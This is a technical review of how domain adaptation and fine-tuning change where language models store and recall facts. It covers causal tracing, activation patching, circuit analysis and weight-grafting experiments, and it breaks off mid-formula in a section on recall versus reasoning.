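# How Specialised Training Changes the Facts Stored in Language Models

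## What domain adaptation is, and how a language model stores and recalls a fact

Domain adaptation is the further training of a general language model on material from one specialist field, such as medicine, law or chemistry. A language model is a neural network that takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its developers first train it on a very large general collection of text. What it learns from this text is encoded in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Adaptation changes some or all of those weights. The base model is the model before adaptation, and the specialist model is the result.

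General models tend to be weaker on specialist material, which is the usual reason for adapting them. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to add knowledge to language models, distinguishes factual knowledge, which can be expressed as statements about the world, from domain knowledge, the specialised information a model needs to do well in a given field. The two overlap a good deal. For example, the fact that warfarin interacts with aspirin is both. But a specialist model also learns vocabulary, document formats and habits of phrasing, so a better score on a medical exam doesn't by itself show that the model learned new facts. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical models, tracked multiple-choice knowledge and the quality of free-form answers separately during training and found that they changed in different ways.

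### Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Continued pretraining applies the original training task, next-token prediction, to raw text from the field. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the actual next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower it. The text has no labels showing which sentences contain facts, so a drug's side effects, the layout of an abstract and the phrase "further research is needed" all contribute to the loss in the same way.

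PMC-LLaMA is an early medical example. *MedLLM* (2026) reports that PMC-LLaMA's makers continued pretraining LLaMA-7B, a general model with 7 billion weights, on 4.8 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The makers of Meditron did the same with models of 7 and 70 billion weights, using 48.1 billion tokens of PubMed articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes a more recent use of the method, with two passes over a German medical corpus, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and two Mistral models. The method, also called domain-adaptive pretraining, can overwrite weights on which general knowledge depends, a known problem that Wang and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting.

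Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, often questions with answers. A medical example might be a question about which antibiotic suits a patient with a penicillin allergy, followed by the correct answer. Each example has an input x and a target y, and training raises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the target's tokens. This trains the model to produce the answer given the question, whereas continued pretraining trains it to predict the text as written.

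Both methods, in their plain form, change every weight, and each specialist model is then as large as the base model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. (The name stands for low-rank adaptation.) Take one weight matrix W in the base model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is very small. The adapted matrix is W + BA, so an input x now produces

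h = Wx + BAx.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model is initially unchanged. Adding BA to W permanently after training lets the specialist run as fast as the base model. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 together. When Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 this way, the file they had to store for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Clinical-Camel, a medical model, is the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 trained on clinical dialogues with QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the frozen weights.

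Training fewer parameters restricts how and where the model can store new facts. The product BA can change W only along r directions, and the person running the training chooses which matrices get a BA. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and froze the rest of each layer. In a run like that, anything the model learns must be stored in the attention weights, even if its earlier facts were stored elsewhere.

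### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one internal plan. Each token enters as a vector, its embedding. From there a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, passes up through the layers, and every layer reads from it and adds to it:

x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + a + m.

Here a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its MLP block (the feed-forward part of the layer).

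Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the stream. An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

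Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and one contribution from each component, where a component is an attention head or an MLP block. It therefore makes sense to ask which components a given answer came from. In this report, an activation is the vector that a component or layer produces on a particular input.

### MLP blocks as memories

MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer layer's weights, and for some time nobody had a good account of what they were for. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, offered one. Treat each row of the first matrix as a key kᵢ and the matching row of the second as a value vᵢ. Leaving out constant terms, the block then computes

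MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

where f sets negative numbers to zero. The product x · kᵢ is large when the incoming vector points the same way as the key, so the block adds up the values whose keys match the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a toy case: one unit in the block responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single strong weight connects it to an output that means "in San Francisco".

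Real blocks are much messier. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 text beginnings that triggered each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while keys in upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. The researchers then checked whether the top token of each value matched the token that actually followed its key's best trigger text. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. In the higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

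Those are patterns of text, and linking them to facts takes a further step. The same experiments also show that storage is more complicated than one slot per fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value that contributed to it. If hundreds of memories contribute to each output, a weight change that teaches the model one new fact will also change its output on other inputs that activate the same keys.

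Newer models use a gated MLP, which scales each coefficient by a second product with the input. The output is still a weighted sum of values, so the MLP can still be read as a key-value memory, as Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They applied this reading to models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and found the units about as easy to interpret as those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations into simpler features.

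### Following one fact through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) was the first influential attempt to find where a model stores a particular fact. It represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
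2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one position, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

They repeated this over layers, positions and 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that same token, restoring only the output of MLP blocks recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only the output of attention recovered at most 1.6. The last layers at the final token were also important, as expected, because the model's prediction is read from there. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer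 MLP blocks recall properties of the subject as the model processes its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they rewrote one MLP matrix so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris, an early case of knowledge editing.

Causal tracing finds the places in a model that matter for recalling a fact, but it doesn't show how information moves between them. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how this happens in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model got right.

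Recall starts with enrichment, in which the vector at the subject's last token gathers attributes of the subject as it moves up through the layers. Most of these attributes are irrelevant to the question. Geva and colleagues showed this by converting the vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with about 4% for the plain embeddings averaged over the subject's tokens. Setting the output of ten successive early MLP blocks to zero cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

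Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. When the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, a few layers at a time, the probability of the right answer dropped by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this drop came at higher layers. So the last position receives information from "is in downtown" first and information about the Space Needle later.

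Attention then picks out the answer. In 68% of the GPT-2 cases, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31% for MLP blocks. The answer had ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting it. In about 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head encoded the link between subject and answer in its own weights, so attention stores some facts as well as moving them.

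In the late layers, several components raise the answer's score, and some of them pay hardly any attention to the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation heads, which attend to a phrase like "is in the city of" and raise the scores of cities in general. "Seattle" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. This also explains why wrong but plausible cities rank just below the right one.

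This account is a good starting point, but it isn't settled. Converting early-layer vectors into vocabulary tokens is only approximate, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, and their two models date from 2019 and 2021. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of analysis on 17 models. Most of the GPT and Llama models fitted the MLP account, but Qwen models fitted it less well. In Qwen, restoring the output of early attention layers brought back much of the answer, and zeroing those layers did a lot of harm. A third test pointed the other way. When the researchers restored the subject's state but kept the most important attention layer corrupted, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost just 8% of the restored effect, compared with 84% when they kept the most important MLP layer corrupted instead. Choe and colleagues attribute this to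 information bypassing the single blocked attention layer. That may be right, but the safer reading is that Qwen relies on early attention and early MLP blocks together. Since Qwen is a common base for specialist models, a study that looks only at MLP blocks could miss part of what adaptation changed.

### What probes, ablation and patching can establish

Such differences between test results are fairly typical. Each test measures something slightly different, and a lot of confusion about stored facts comes from interpreting one test's results as if they came from another.

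A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. If it can tell from the vector at layer 12 whether a drug is an antibiotic, the information is present at layer 12, but the model may not use it there. Later components respond only to certain directions in the residual stream, and the information may lie along a direction that none of them read, or may only correlate with what the model does use. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore advise using probes only to form hypotheses, which causal tests must then confirm. Probes can also score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In a baseline comparison by Ye and colleagues, probes for various concepts scored 0.83 on the MLP activations of a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.80 when the network's weights were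 random.

Ablation removes a component's output, usually by replacing it with zeros or an average, and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. If the answer changes, that suggests the model needed the component on that input. But zeros may be so unlike what the later layers normally receive that they disrupt the whole computation, including the recall of facts. Ablation can also make a component look much less important than it normally is, because other components may compensate for its removal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites work in which other components made up for about 70% of the loss when one was ablated.

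Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, typically on a prompt that differs in a single respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. If a patch switches the answer from Rome to Paris, the patched activation therefore carries information about which landmark it is. Causal tracing is also a form of patching, but it uses noise instead of a second prompt. Its results are sensitive to the amount of noise, because with slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes recover the answer without a patch.

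Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. The two tests can easily give different results. If an answer needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the answer back, but corrupting A alone has no effect. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore overlook part of the mechanism.

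Even a successful restoration is limited evidence of where a model stores a fact. An activation at layer 20 already reflects the computation of the 19 layers before it, so the fact may come from weights in a much earlier layer. The restored activation is also sufficient only while the rest of the model works as usual on prompts like those tested. The choice of measure can mislead too, because the same push towards an answer may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how likely the answer was to begin with. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching only one direction within an activation can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use for it. Sharkey and colleagues note that others dispute how far this undermines such experiments.

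### Written, moved or amplified

Suppose a base model can't name the enzyme that a certain drug inhibits, and the specialist model can. Adaptation may have written a new association into the weights. Or the base model may have already learned the association, since general training text includes a great deal of medicine, but with contributions to the final sum that were too weak to determine the answer. In that case, adaptation made existing components use the association more strongly. For facts the base model could already recall, adaptation may also have moved recall to different layers or from one type of component to another. One training run could have all of these effects, each on different facts.

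The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct a fact, because they need to know which weights hold it now. It also matters for monitoring, since a monitor built on the base model's activations may fail if the fact has moved. Exam scores can't distinguish the possibilities, because the specialised model answers correctly in every case, and a probe on that model alone can't distinguish them either. Researchers need to compare it with the base model and run causal tests to find which components produce the answer in each.

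Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 LoRA update with the matrix it modified, an attention matrix halfway up GPT-3. The part of the original matrix that lay along the update's directions had a size of 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along the matrix's own strongest directions. The update itself had a size of 6.91, about twenty times the 0.32 in the original matrix, so training had amplified directions that were already faintly present. They took this to mean that adaptation brings out features the base model had learned but not emphasised.

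That conclusion is reasonable for the tasks tested, such as turning questions into database queries and judging whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks require a skill but hardly any new facts, and only attention weights could change during training. Hu and colleagues doubted that such small updates would be enough for, say, a language absent from the model's earlier training. It is hard to tell from ordinary medical text whether facts behave the same way, because nobody knows exactly what was in the base model's training data. A cleaner test would use facts that could not have been in that data.

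## Experiments with invented facts: where newly learned facts are written and read

Researchers who need facts that no model can have seen usually invent them. For *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) made up tens of thousands of people, giving each a random first, middle and last name, birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. Liora Shane Driscoll, for example, was born on 5 December 1935, lives in Newport News and is an expert in agronomy. Because Driscoll's field was chosen at random, the base model can't already know it or infer it. If the model completes "Liora Shane Driscoll majors in the field of" with "agronomy" after further training, that training almost certainly supplied the fact.

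*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a largely theoretical study, also uses synthetic biographies because they are independent of what the base model already knew. It limits each training example to a single fact to keep the mathematics manageable.

Ou and colleagues' training text consisted of 133,408 short biographies of 50,000 people, about ten million tokens. Each person appears between 1 and 27 times, to imitate real text, where a few subjects get most of the coverage. Each sentence follows one of 50 templates for its attribute. About one person in five is a real celebrity with invented details. The base models had very probably read about these celebrities, but not about their new employers, so comparing them with wholly invented people shows whether already knowing about a person helps a model learn new facts about them. The researchers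 continued pretraining four small models on this text: GPT-2 Small (124 million weights), GPT-2 Medium (355 million), TinyLlama (1.1 billion) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). Training lasted between 7 and 25 epochs (passes through the text).

### Finding a knowledge circuit

A transformer can be described as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLP blocks. Because these components all share the residual stream, an edge runs from each one to every later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Phi-1.5 has 886,597. A knowledge circuit is the subset of components and edges that is enough to recall a given kind of fact, such as where people live.

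The direct way to find a circuit is to apply activation patching to one edge at a time, where an edge carries the output of one component to another. This takes far too long with so many edges and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), so Ou and colleagues used a quick estimate called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024).

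EAP-IG needs two prompts. The clean prompt might be "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of", and the corrupted prompt then has another person's name of the same length. The loss L in this calculation is different from the training loss. It is the model's raw score for the other person's city minus its raw score for Driscoll's, so it falls as the model comes to favour the right answer. Let zᵤ be the output of u on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. A first estimate of how much the loss would change if u passed on the corrupted value is

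(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where ∇ᵥL is the slope of the loss with respect to v's input. A single backward pass through the network gives this slope for every component, so nobody has to patch the edges one at a time.

But the slope describes the loss only at the clean prompt. The loss can be flat there and still change a good deal on the way to the corrupted prompt, in which case an important edge gets a score near zero. EAP-IG deals with this by averaging the slope over m points between the two prompts:

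S(e) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL( z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) ), for k = 1 to m.

Here z and z′ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and Ou and colleagues set m to 5. They ranked all edges by the absolute value of S(e) and kept enough of the top ones to retain over 70% of the full model's performance on the task.

The resulting circuits are large. GPT-2 Small needed 8,000 edges, about a quarter of the total, and Phi-1.5 needed 50,000, about 6%. On simpler tasks, Hanna and colleagues had aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges. They also warn that two circuits can share most of their parts and still differ in how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. Tests that run a circuit therefore deserve more weight than comparisons of which edges it contains.

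### Familiar subjects and frequent facts

Ou and colleagues tested each circuit on facts of the same kind that they had not used to find it. They counted how often the first token of the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Throughout training, circuits did better on new facts about celebrities than on facts about invented people, and so did the full models. Ou and colleagues conclude that a model learns a fact more efficiently when it already knows the subject.

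That seems likely, but the names may account for part of the gap. A celebrity's name is distinctive from the start, while the invented names come from shared pools. Thousands of people share a first name and thousands more share a surname, so the model has to learn to tell them apart.

Facts about people who appeared often in the training text were also easier to recall than facts about people who appeared once. Ou and colleagues found that the model had not built better circuits for the frequent people. Circuits found using rarely mentioned people worked about as well on frequent people as the frequent people's own circuits did, while the frequent people's circuits did badly on rare people. So the model seems to use the same mechanism to read out anyone's city, and repetition improves the stored information about the particular person.

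### From forming a circuit to optimising it

Ou and colleagues next asked how the circuits change as training proceeds. Their main measure is circuit entropy, which shows how evenly importance is spread over a circuit's edges. Each edge's share of the total is

P(e) = |S(e)| / Σ |S(e′)|

with the sum taken over all edges e′ in the circuit, and the entropy is

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e).

If a circuit has four edges and each has a quarter of the importance, its entropy is H = −4 × 0.25 × log 0.25 = 1.39, using natural logarithms. If one edge has a share of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the first contributes 0.25 and the other three 0.23 each, so H = 0.94, the same as for a circuit with about two and a half equally important edges. A fall in entropy therefore means that importance is concentrated in fewer edges.

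Entropy fell in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown began at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. At about the same points, the circuits' overlap with their final versions also began to grow more slowly. Ou and colleagues describe this as a shift from a formation phase to an optimisation phase. In the formation phase, training determines which components and edges belong to the circuit. In the optimisation phase, that layout stays much the same while the computations inside it improve.

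A curve that falls fast and then flattens is weak evidence for two phases, since many training curves have that shape. In the two larger models, the supposed formation phase was over after a single pass through the text. Better evidence comes from an experiment on GPT-2 Small that separates a circuit's layout from its weights. Ou and colleagues took the layouts from the start of training, just before the shift, just after it and the end of training. They imposed each one on the model at every checkpoint, so the set of edges stayed fixed while the weights changed.

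None of the four layouts improved during the formation phase. All of them improved during the optimisation phase, and the two later layouts ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. This is a relative gain in the top-ten measure, and nobody has shown that it holds for the other three models. Some advantage was to be expected, because the later layouts came from weights closer to those of the final model. Still, the experiment shows that the new layout alone was not enough, since performance did not improve until the weights had adjusted to it. The earliest layout also improved, so the model must have carried some of the new facts along routes that existed from the start.

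### Deep layers first

To find out which parts of the network change first, Ou and colleagues sorted the attention heads in the two GPT-2 models by what they respond to. Mover heads attend to the subject's name and carry its attributes to the last position. Relation heads, described earlier, attend to the words for the relation. They counted a head as a mover head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens to the head's effect on the answer, and as a relation head if the subject's tokens contributed less than a tenth as much.

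In the formation phase, mover heads grew from almost none to a stable share of the circuit, while relation heads became fewer. Both changes happened mainly in the middle and deeper layers (those nearer the output). The circuit also lost edges that start in lower layers and gained edges that start in middle and deeper ones. After the shift, these proportions barely changed.

The researchers also converted the vector at the last position into token scores after each layer. Early in training, the right answer ranked low even in the deeper layers. Later in training, it was already near the top by the middle-to-late layers. They conclude that circuits develop from deep to shallow, with deeper layers first learning to extract an attribute from the subject's vector and shallower layers then learning to put richer information into that vector.

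The evidence for the first half of this claim is fairly direct, at least in the GPT-2 models, but the second half is more of an inference. Performance kept rising after the layout had settled, and Geva and colleagues' account of recall makes the lower MLP blocks an obvious candidate for what was improving. But the measurements at the last position don't show what the lower layers wrote at the subject's name. Better MLP blocks in the upper layers could have produced the same rise.

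### Larger models, real text and original pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on models of up to 8 billion weights. They took 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog", gave each a made-up name, and trained the models on what each concept is, has and can do. Their test questions used sentence templates that the models had not seen in training. They measured how densely connected and how centralised each concept's circuit was. Several of these measures rose sharply over the first one and a half epochs, then slowly, and levelled off after about epoch 5. The circuits of better-learned concepts tended to score higher, with rank correlations of about 0.41 to 0.45. This partly supports the two-phase picture, though Yao and colleagues didn't measure entropy or repeat the experiment with fixed layouts.

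In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained models on up-to-date versions of Wikipedia articles. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The model's circuit lost much of its overlap with the base model's circuit in the first epoch and continued to drift, while the circuits' performance went up and down. They found no sign of a stable circuit that training gradually strengthens.

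The two sets of overlap figures can be reconciled. Ou and colleagues compared each circuit with the final one, and Mousavi and colleagues compared each with the first, so a circuit that steadily moved from one layout to another would produce both results. The unstable recall is harder to explain. One possible reason is that Mousavi and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, which are parts of attention, so the model couldn't store anything new in its MLP blocks. Their articles also mixed the new facts with much other text, and some of the facts replaced older ones. I would not assume that circuits settle in a real adaptation run just because they settle in training on templated biographies.

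Circuits also change throughout a model's original pretraining. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, with the finished model. They used a different tracing method, which works backwards from the answer and keeps only the larger contributions. The number of attention heads involved in recalling facts grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Most of the early heads contributed to all kinds of tokens, and heads that helped only with particular answers appeared later. Those specialised heads changed often. The finished model shared only about a fifth of them with the last checkpoint before it, although nearly 2 trillion tokens of training separated the two.

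The MLP blocks looked much more stable, and all 32 took part throughout. Hakimi and colleagues point out that their method may exaggerate this stability. They treated each block as one unit, though its thousands of neurons could change roles separately, and they set a much higher threshold for MLP blocks than for heads. Like Ou and colleagues, they found that attention heads change roles as a model learns facts, but neither study shows that the facts are in those heads.

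### Swapping weights instead of activations

A circuit shows which connections matter for an answer, but not which of the weights that training changed contain the new fact. Activation patching also has trouble locating those weights. Suppose a researcher copies a fine-tuned model's residual stream at layer 20 into the base model at one token position, and the base model then outputs the name of an actor's invented co-star. Any layer up to 20 may have retrieved the name, and the patch has also overwritten everything the base model had computed at that position.

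Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, avoid this by swapping weights. Their method, dynamic weight grafting, runs the base model on a prompt one token at a time. At chosen tokens, it replaces the weights of chosen components with the fine-tuned versions, then restores the base weights. If x is the vector entering an MLP block, the block normally produces x + m_base(x), and with the graft it produces x + m_tuned(x). The graft changes only what the block adds, so x keeps all its upstream information. Later tokens can attend to the results as usual.

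Nief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The main training set described 1,000 invented films, each starring two real actors. It used five article-style templates and five shorter ones, several of which were questions with answers. Test prompts took the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely, partly because a name can begin with different tokens ("R", "Rob" or "Robert").

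### Two routes to the same fact

In the first experiments, the researchers swapped all the weights at some tokens and none at others. The table gives the results for the prompt above.

| Where the fine-tuned weights ran | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Full or nearly full accuracy in all four models |
| Every token except those | Near zero, like the base model |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, against 100% for the fully fine-tuned model; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
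| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Every token except the last | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

Nief and colleagues describe two pathways. In the enrichment pathway, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while the model processes the first actor's name, and the base model's existing mechanisms can then extract it at the last token. Geva and colleagues had found the same process for older facts. In the recall pathway, the model processes the name with base weights, which contain no information about the new film, and the fine-tuned weights supply the co-star at the last token. Attention presumably carries the first actor's identity there, and the late layers map it to the learned name.

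The first row of the table shows that fine-tuned weights at those two places are enough. The second shows that they are needed in at least one of them, since fine-tuned weights everywhere else achieve almost nothing. Nief and colleagues say that either pathway can be sufficient but at least one is necessary. This is true of some facts in some models, but the two pathways are not equally strong. Without fine-tuned weights at the last token, three of the four models failed almost completely. Other tokens also contribute something, since in every model but Gemma, fine-tuned weights at all tokens except the actor's name did better than fine-tuned weights at the last token alone.

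The last token of that prompt is "with", which belongs to the relation, so the relation word might have mattered more than the position. The researchers therefore tested a question that ends in "An actor named", and the last token was just as important there. The pattern also held when the actors were invented, and when real films were assigned the wrong casts, so that the new facts contradicted old ones. Training with a learning rate ten times lower and some general text mixed in produced the same pattern but made each pathway weaker on its own.

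These results show at which tokens the changed weights have an effect, but not yet which weights those are, because a transformer applies the same matrices at every token.

### The part played by late layers

To find the weights behind the recall pathway, Nief and colleagues needed to separate learning a fact from learning the kind of task. They used a known weakness of language models. A model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" often can't complete the sentence when Cage's name comes first. They trained one model on both orders and another on only one. The second model had learned how such sentences work, but not the reversed facts they tested it on. They then moved parts of the first model into the second, at the last token only.

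Together, the MLP blocks and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance in Gemma and Llama. The output matrix turns the combined results of a layer's heads into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. Moving the MLP blocks without the output matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The rest of attention, which determines which positions the heads attend to, made little difference once the model had learned the task.

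A stricter experiment started from the base model, which had learned neither the task nor the facts. The researchers gave it attention weights from a model trained on similar sentences about other people. They took only the output matrices and the MLP blocks in the upper half of the layers from the model trained on the tested facts, again at the last token. This hybrid reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. A fair number of facts can therefore be read from late weights alone, as long as attention has learned to bring the right information to them. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, the version presented at ICLR 2026, also places the fact-specific step in the MLP blocks of the final layers.

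This differs from the findings of Meng and colleagues, who traced recall to MLP blocks in the middle layers, and of Geva and colleagues, who found that disabling attention damaged extraction more than disabling MLP blocks did. Nief and colleagues think the second difference arises because disabling a component destroys information that later layers need. That may be part of the explanation, but the earlier studies looked at facts from pretraining, which appear in many contexts over a long period of training. A few epochs of fine-tuning could easily store facts in different parts of the model.

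*In-Cell Learning* (2026) provides some independent support for late storage. It measured how much information about synthetic facts different parts of a model could absorb. Late MLP layers absorbed 113 bits per million trainable weights, compared with 49 for early layers and 46 for middle ones. However, the set-up was unusual because it tightly constrained how the weights could change. The figures also measure capacity for new facts, and ordinary training may not write facts where capacity is greatest.

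Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on real facts, using Wikipedia articles about twenty films released after the model, with five rewordings of each article. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and the last token again recovered nearly all of the performance, while using them only at all other tokens did no better than the base model. Each pathway alone was weaker than it had been with invented films. The sample is small, and Gemma's original training data may have included announcements of some of the films, but the result makes it less likely that the two pathways are a product of the templates.

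### How the two accounts fit together

Ou and colleagues followed models through training, while Nief and colleagues examined the parts of finished models, and their results agree on a good deal. The enrichment pathway needs lower layers that add information to the subject's vector and upper layers that extract it. Ou and colleagues think these two abilities develop one after the other.

It is unclear how the recall pathway fits into the deep-to-shallow account. Ou and colleagues saw deeper layers become more important early in training and took this to mean that the model was learning to extract facts, but it could also mean that the model was writing facts into those layers. Their measurements can't distinguish these explanations, and grafting weights from a series of checkpoints would be a good way to do so. The choice of models may also matter. Ou and colleagues' evidence on individual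 heads comes from GPT-2, and GPT-2 XL was one of the models in which Nief and colleagues found weak recall at the last token. Gemma and Llama, which are closer to the models people now adapt, relied on it much more.

It seems most likely that further training can write the same fact in more than one place, and that how much is stored in each place depends on the model and how it was trained. A correction that changes only what the model adds at the subject's name could therefore leave a second copy in the late layers, where the model can still read it at the last token.

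How far this carries over to a medical or legal model is uncertain. The largest model in the two main studies has only 2.8 billion weights. Ou and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion, partly because their circuit method needs so much computation, and they argue from earlier work that findings on small models often hold for larger ones. Their ten million tokens are also a tiny fraction of what a medical model like Meditron is trained on, and their models saw the same biographies up to 25 times. Specialist training tends to use far more text and repeat it less.

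The invented facts also differ from specialist knowledge. Driscoll's city is unrelated to Driscoll's employer, but a drug's class is closely tied to its side effects, and a model could use such connections to store new facts more compactly. Medical papers spread a finding over several paragraphs and qualify it, while a template states one fact in one sentence. Because the base model never knew the invented facts, these experiments can show how training writes a new fact but not how it amplifies or moves an existing one.

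Finally, the test prompts closely resemble the training sentences. One of Nief and colleagues' training templates contains a question about who stars in a film with a given actor, followed by an answer that begins "An actor named". The test question is worded almost identically. Training on such sentences may favour a direct link from the name to the answer at the last token, and the recall pathway looks like such a link. A model can learn this link without being able to use the fact in a chain of reasoning.

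## Experiments on use: facts a model can repeat but not reason with

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reason with new facts as well as repeat them. They took the facts from STaRK, a public database that links entities such as genes, drugs and academic papers by named relations. The facts are real but obscure, and the base models answered at most 6% of the questions about them correctly before fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen-2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights) and three Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion).

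The model was trained on single-fact questions with answers, such as which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin). It was then tested on a question that combines the two facts and was not in the training material, "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" To answer directly, the model has to link the embryo to IGFBP3 and then IGFBP3 to Mecasermin internally. An embryo expresses thousands of genes, so the first fact is closer to an arbitrary pairing than to useful biology.

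The experiments also include intersection questions. The model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin and that ALB carries Propiolactone, along with distractors such as a side effect of Acitretin. The model must then name the protein that carries both drugs. This is much easier because the model has already learned to give the same answer for each drug alone.

### The knowing-using gap

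Dai and colleagues call the difference between recall and use the knowing-using gap, and they measure it in two ways. The accuracy gap is

ΔA = A_mem − A_gen,

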